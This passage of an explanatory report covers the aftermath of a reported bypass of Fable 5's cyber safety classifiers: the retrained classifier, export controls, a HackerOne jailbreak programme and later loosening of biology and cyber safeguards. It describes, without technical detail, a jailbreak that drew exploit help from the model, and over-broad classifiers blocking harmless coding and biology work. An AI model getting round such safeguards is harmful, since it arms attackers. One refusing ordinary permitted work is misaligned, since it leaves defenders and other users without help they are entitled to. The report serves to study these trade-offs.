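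In July, after the dispute, Anthropic published detailed lists of what the classifiers should block. Finding a weakness counts as low-risk if other tools can already find it, and high-risk if other widely available models would miss it. The classifiers still block a large fraction of the low-risk requests. Developing exploits also counts as high-risk, so the one demonstration in Amazon's report is harder to dismiss as routine defensive work, even if weaker models could produce it too. If the lists had been public in June, the two sides could at least have argued about the same categories.

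### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts or a separate result for variants, so the figure is weak evidence that the classifier would stop attackers who change the wording again.

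Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that such coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. Her earlier prediction was half right. Anthropic did block the technique, if its figure is correct, but the repair made the model less useful to defenders.

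The benefit of the repair is harder to judge because the substitute, Opus 4.8, could also find the same weaknesses and reproduce the same exploit. Someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may therefore get much the same help as before. The repair is useful mainly if the technique could also have drawn out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, which officials feared and Anthropic denied. If Anthropic was right about the severity, the repair inconvenienced defenders and improved security very little.

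According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the original safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with the decision to impose controls. But outsiders cannot check what CAISI tested. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

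The classifier may not have been the only reason for lifting the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, more staff for joint research, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

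Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where outside researchers could report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also began setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying temporary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. These measures should help researchers who lack Amazon's contacts. They would not have prevented the June dispute by themselves, because Amazon had already reached Anthropic. The companies and the government lacked an agreed way to decide how serious the report was.

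Amazon found the bypass after the release on 9 June and reported it within days, so the repair took about three weeks. The public could use the unrepaired model for less than four days, because Anthropic had switched it off. The repair was quick compared with the four months Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak. But Anthropic's most powerful product was offline, so it had more reason to hurry than a developer whose model is still earning money would have, and Amazon and the government were helping to review the evidence.

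This case shows that a developer can retrain a classifier and restore a worldwide service in three weeks. Like the other single incidents, it is a poor guide to typical repair times, especially for bias, which developers rarely face this much pressure to fix.

### Loosening the safeguards

Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions at launch, for reasons unrelated to Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests had found the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. A more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so the company started with a very broad one. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task.

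Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology requests to block, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that, in its tests, the new classifier sent biology questions to a weaker model, Opus 5, about 85% less often. Fable 5 should now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

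A developer could cut blocks by 85% simply by raising the classifier's cut-off, but the classifier would then miss more harmful requests. Anthropic says it improved the classifier's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. It did not publish the share of harmful requests that the old and new versions miss, so outsiders cannot tell whether the less intrusive safeguard is also less safe.

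Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards in September, when it released Fable 5.1. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. This was partly because Anthropic now let the public use the model to find software weaknesses, though still not to develop exploits for them. Under the new policy, most of what Amazon's researchers had obtained in June would no longer count as a bypass.
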